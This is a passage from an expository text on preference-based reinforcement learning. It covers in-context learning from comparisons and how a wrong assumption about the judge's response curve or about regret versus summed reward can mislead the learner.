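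Experience with related tasks can further reduce the number of questions. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible goals, so it takes at least ten answers to single out one of 1,024, but three may be enough if experience has already narrowed the possibilities to eight. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer on many tasks to provide this kind of knowledge. For a new task, the transformer receives a few preferences as part of its input and chooses actions without any change to its weights.

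One version of the network receives pairs of actions and the preferred action in each pair. The other receives two complete runs and a judgment of which is better. In the simplest form of training, the network learns to predict the best action in a given state from these preferences. Someone must supply the best actions for the training tasks, so Dong and colleagues also developed forms of training that use preferences alone. In tests on simple choice problems, navigation and simulated control, the networks performed about as well as similar ones trained with full rewards.

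A program generated the preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, but the learner doesn't need this information. The method is practical, but it has no guarantee on the number of comparisons needed, and it assumes that new tasks resemble the training tasks. It also spreads the work over many training tasks rather than eliminating it.

### When the judge follows another formula

Most of the guarantees require the learner to know the formula that turns differences in score into answers. Wang and colleagues proved that if two formulas are possible and the learner doesn't know which is right, the best policy may be impossible to identify.

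The two corridors illustrate the danger. Suppose the judge compares every trip with the same 11-step trip, and prefers a 10-step trip to it 73 per cent of the time and a 100-step trip 1 per cent of the time. Under the logistic curve, the 10-step trip is better by 1.0 and the 100-step trip is worse by 4.6. The unreliable corridor's average lead over the reliable one is then 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about +0.4, so the learner chooses it. But a curve that approaches certainty more slowly, such as the cumulative Cauchy distribution, fits the same answers with differences of 0.9 and 31.8. The average lead is then −2.4, and the reliable corridor is better. More answers of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in whichever curve it had assumed.

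A mistake about which quantity judges add up can be less serious, depending on its direction. If judges compare regret but the learner assumes they compare summed reward, it mistakes optimal advantages for rewards. In a task without randomness, the two differ only by a potential, so only an added constant can mislead the learner.

The opposite mistake, treating the fitted numbers as advantages when judges compared summed reward, is worse because the learner then picks the action with the highest immediate reward. For the delivery robot, every step carries the same penalty, so all corridors would look equally good. This agrees with simulations by Knox and colleagues, in which the summed-reward learner coped better with such a mismatch than the regret learner.

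There is little general theory about such mistakes. Skalse and colleagues name wrong assumptions about the data as an open problem. Most guarantees on the number of answers also assume that the learner can represent the true reward. Assmus and colleagues give a bound that holds even if the judge's forecast contains the most harmful error possible up to a fixed size, but it still assumes that the judge follows the logistic curve.
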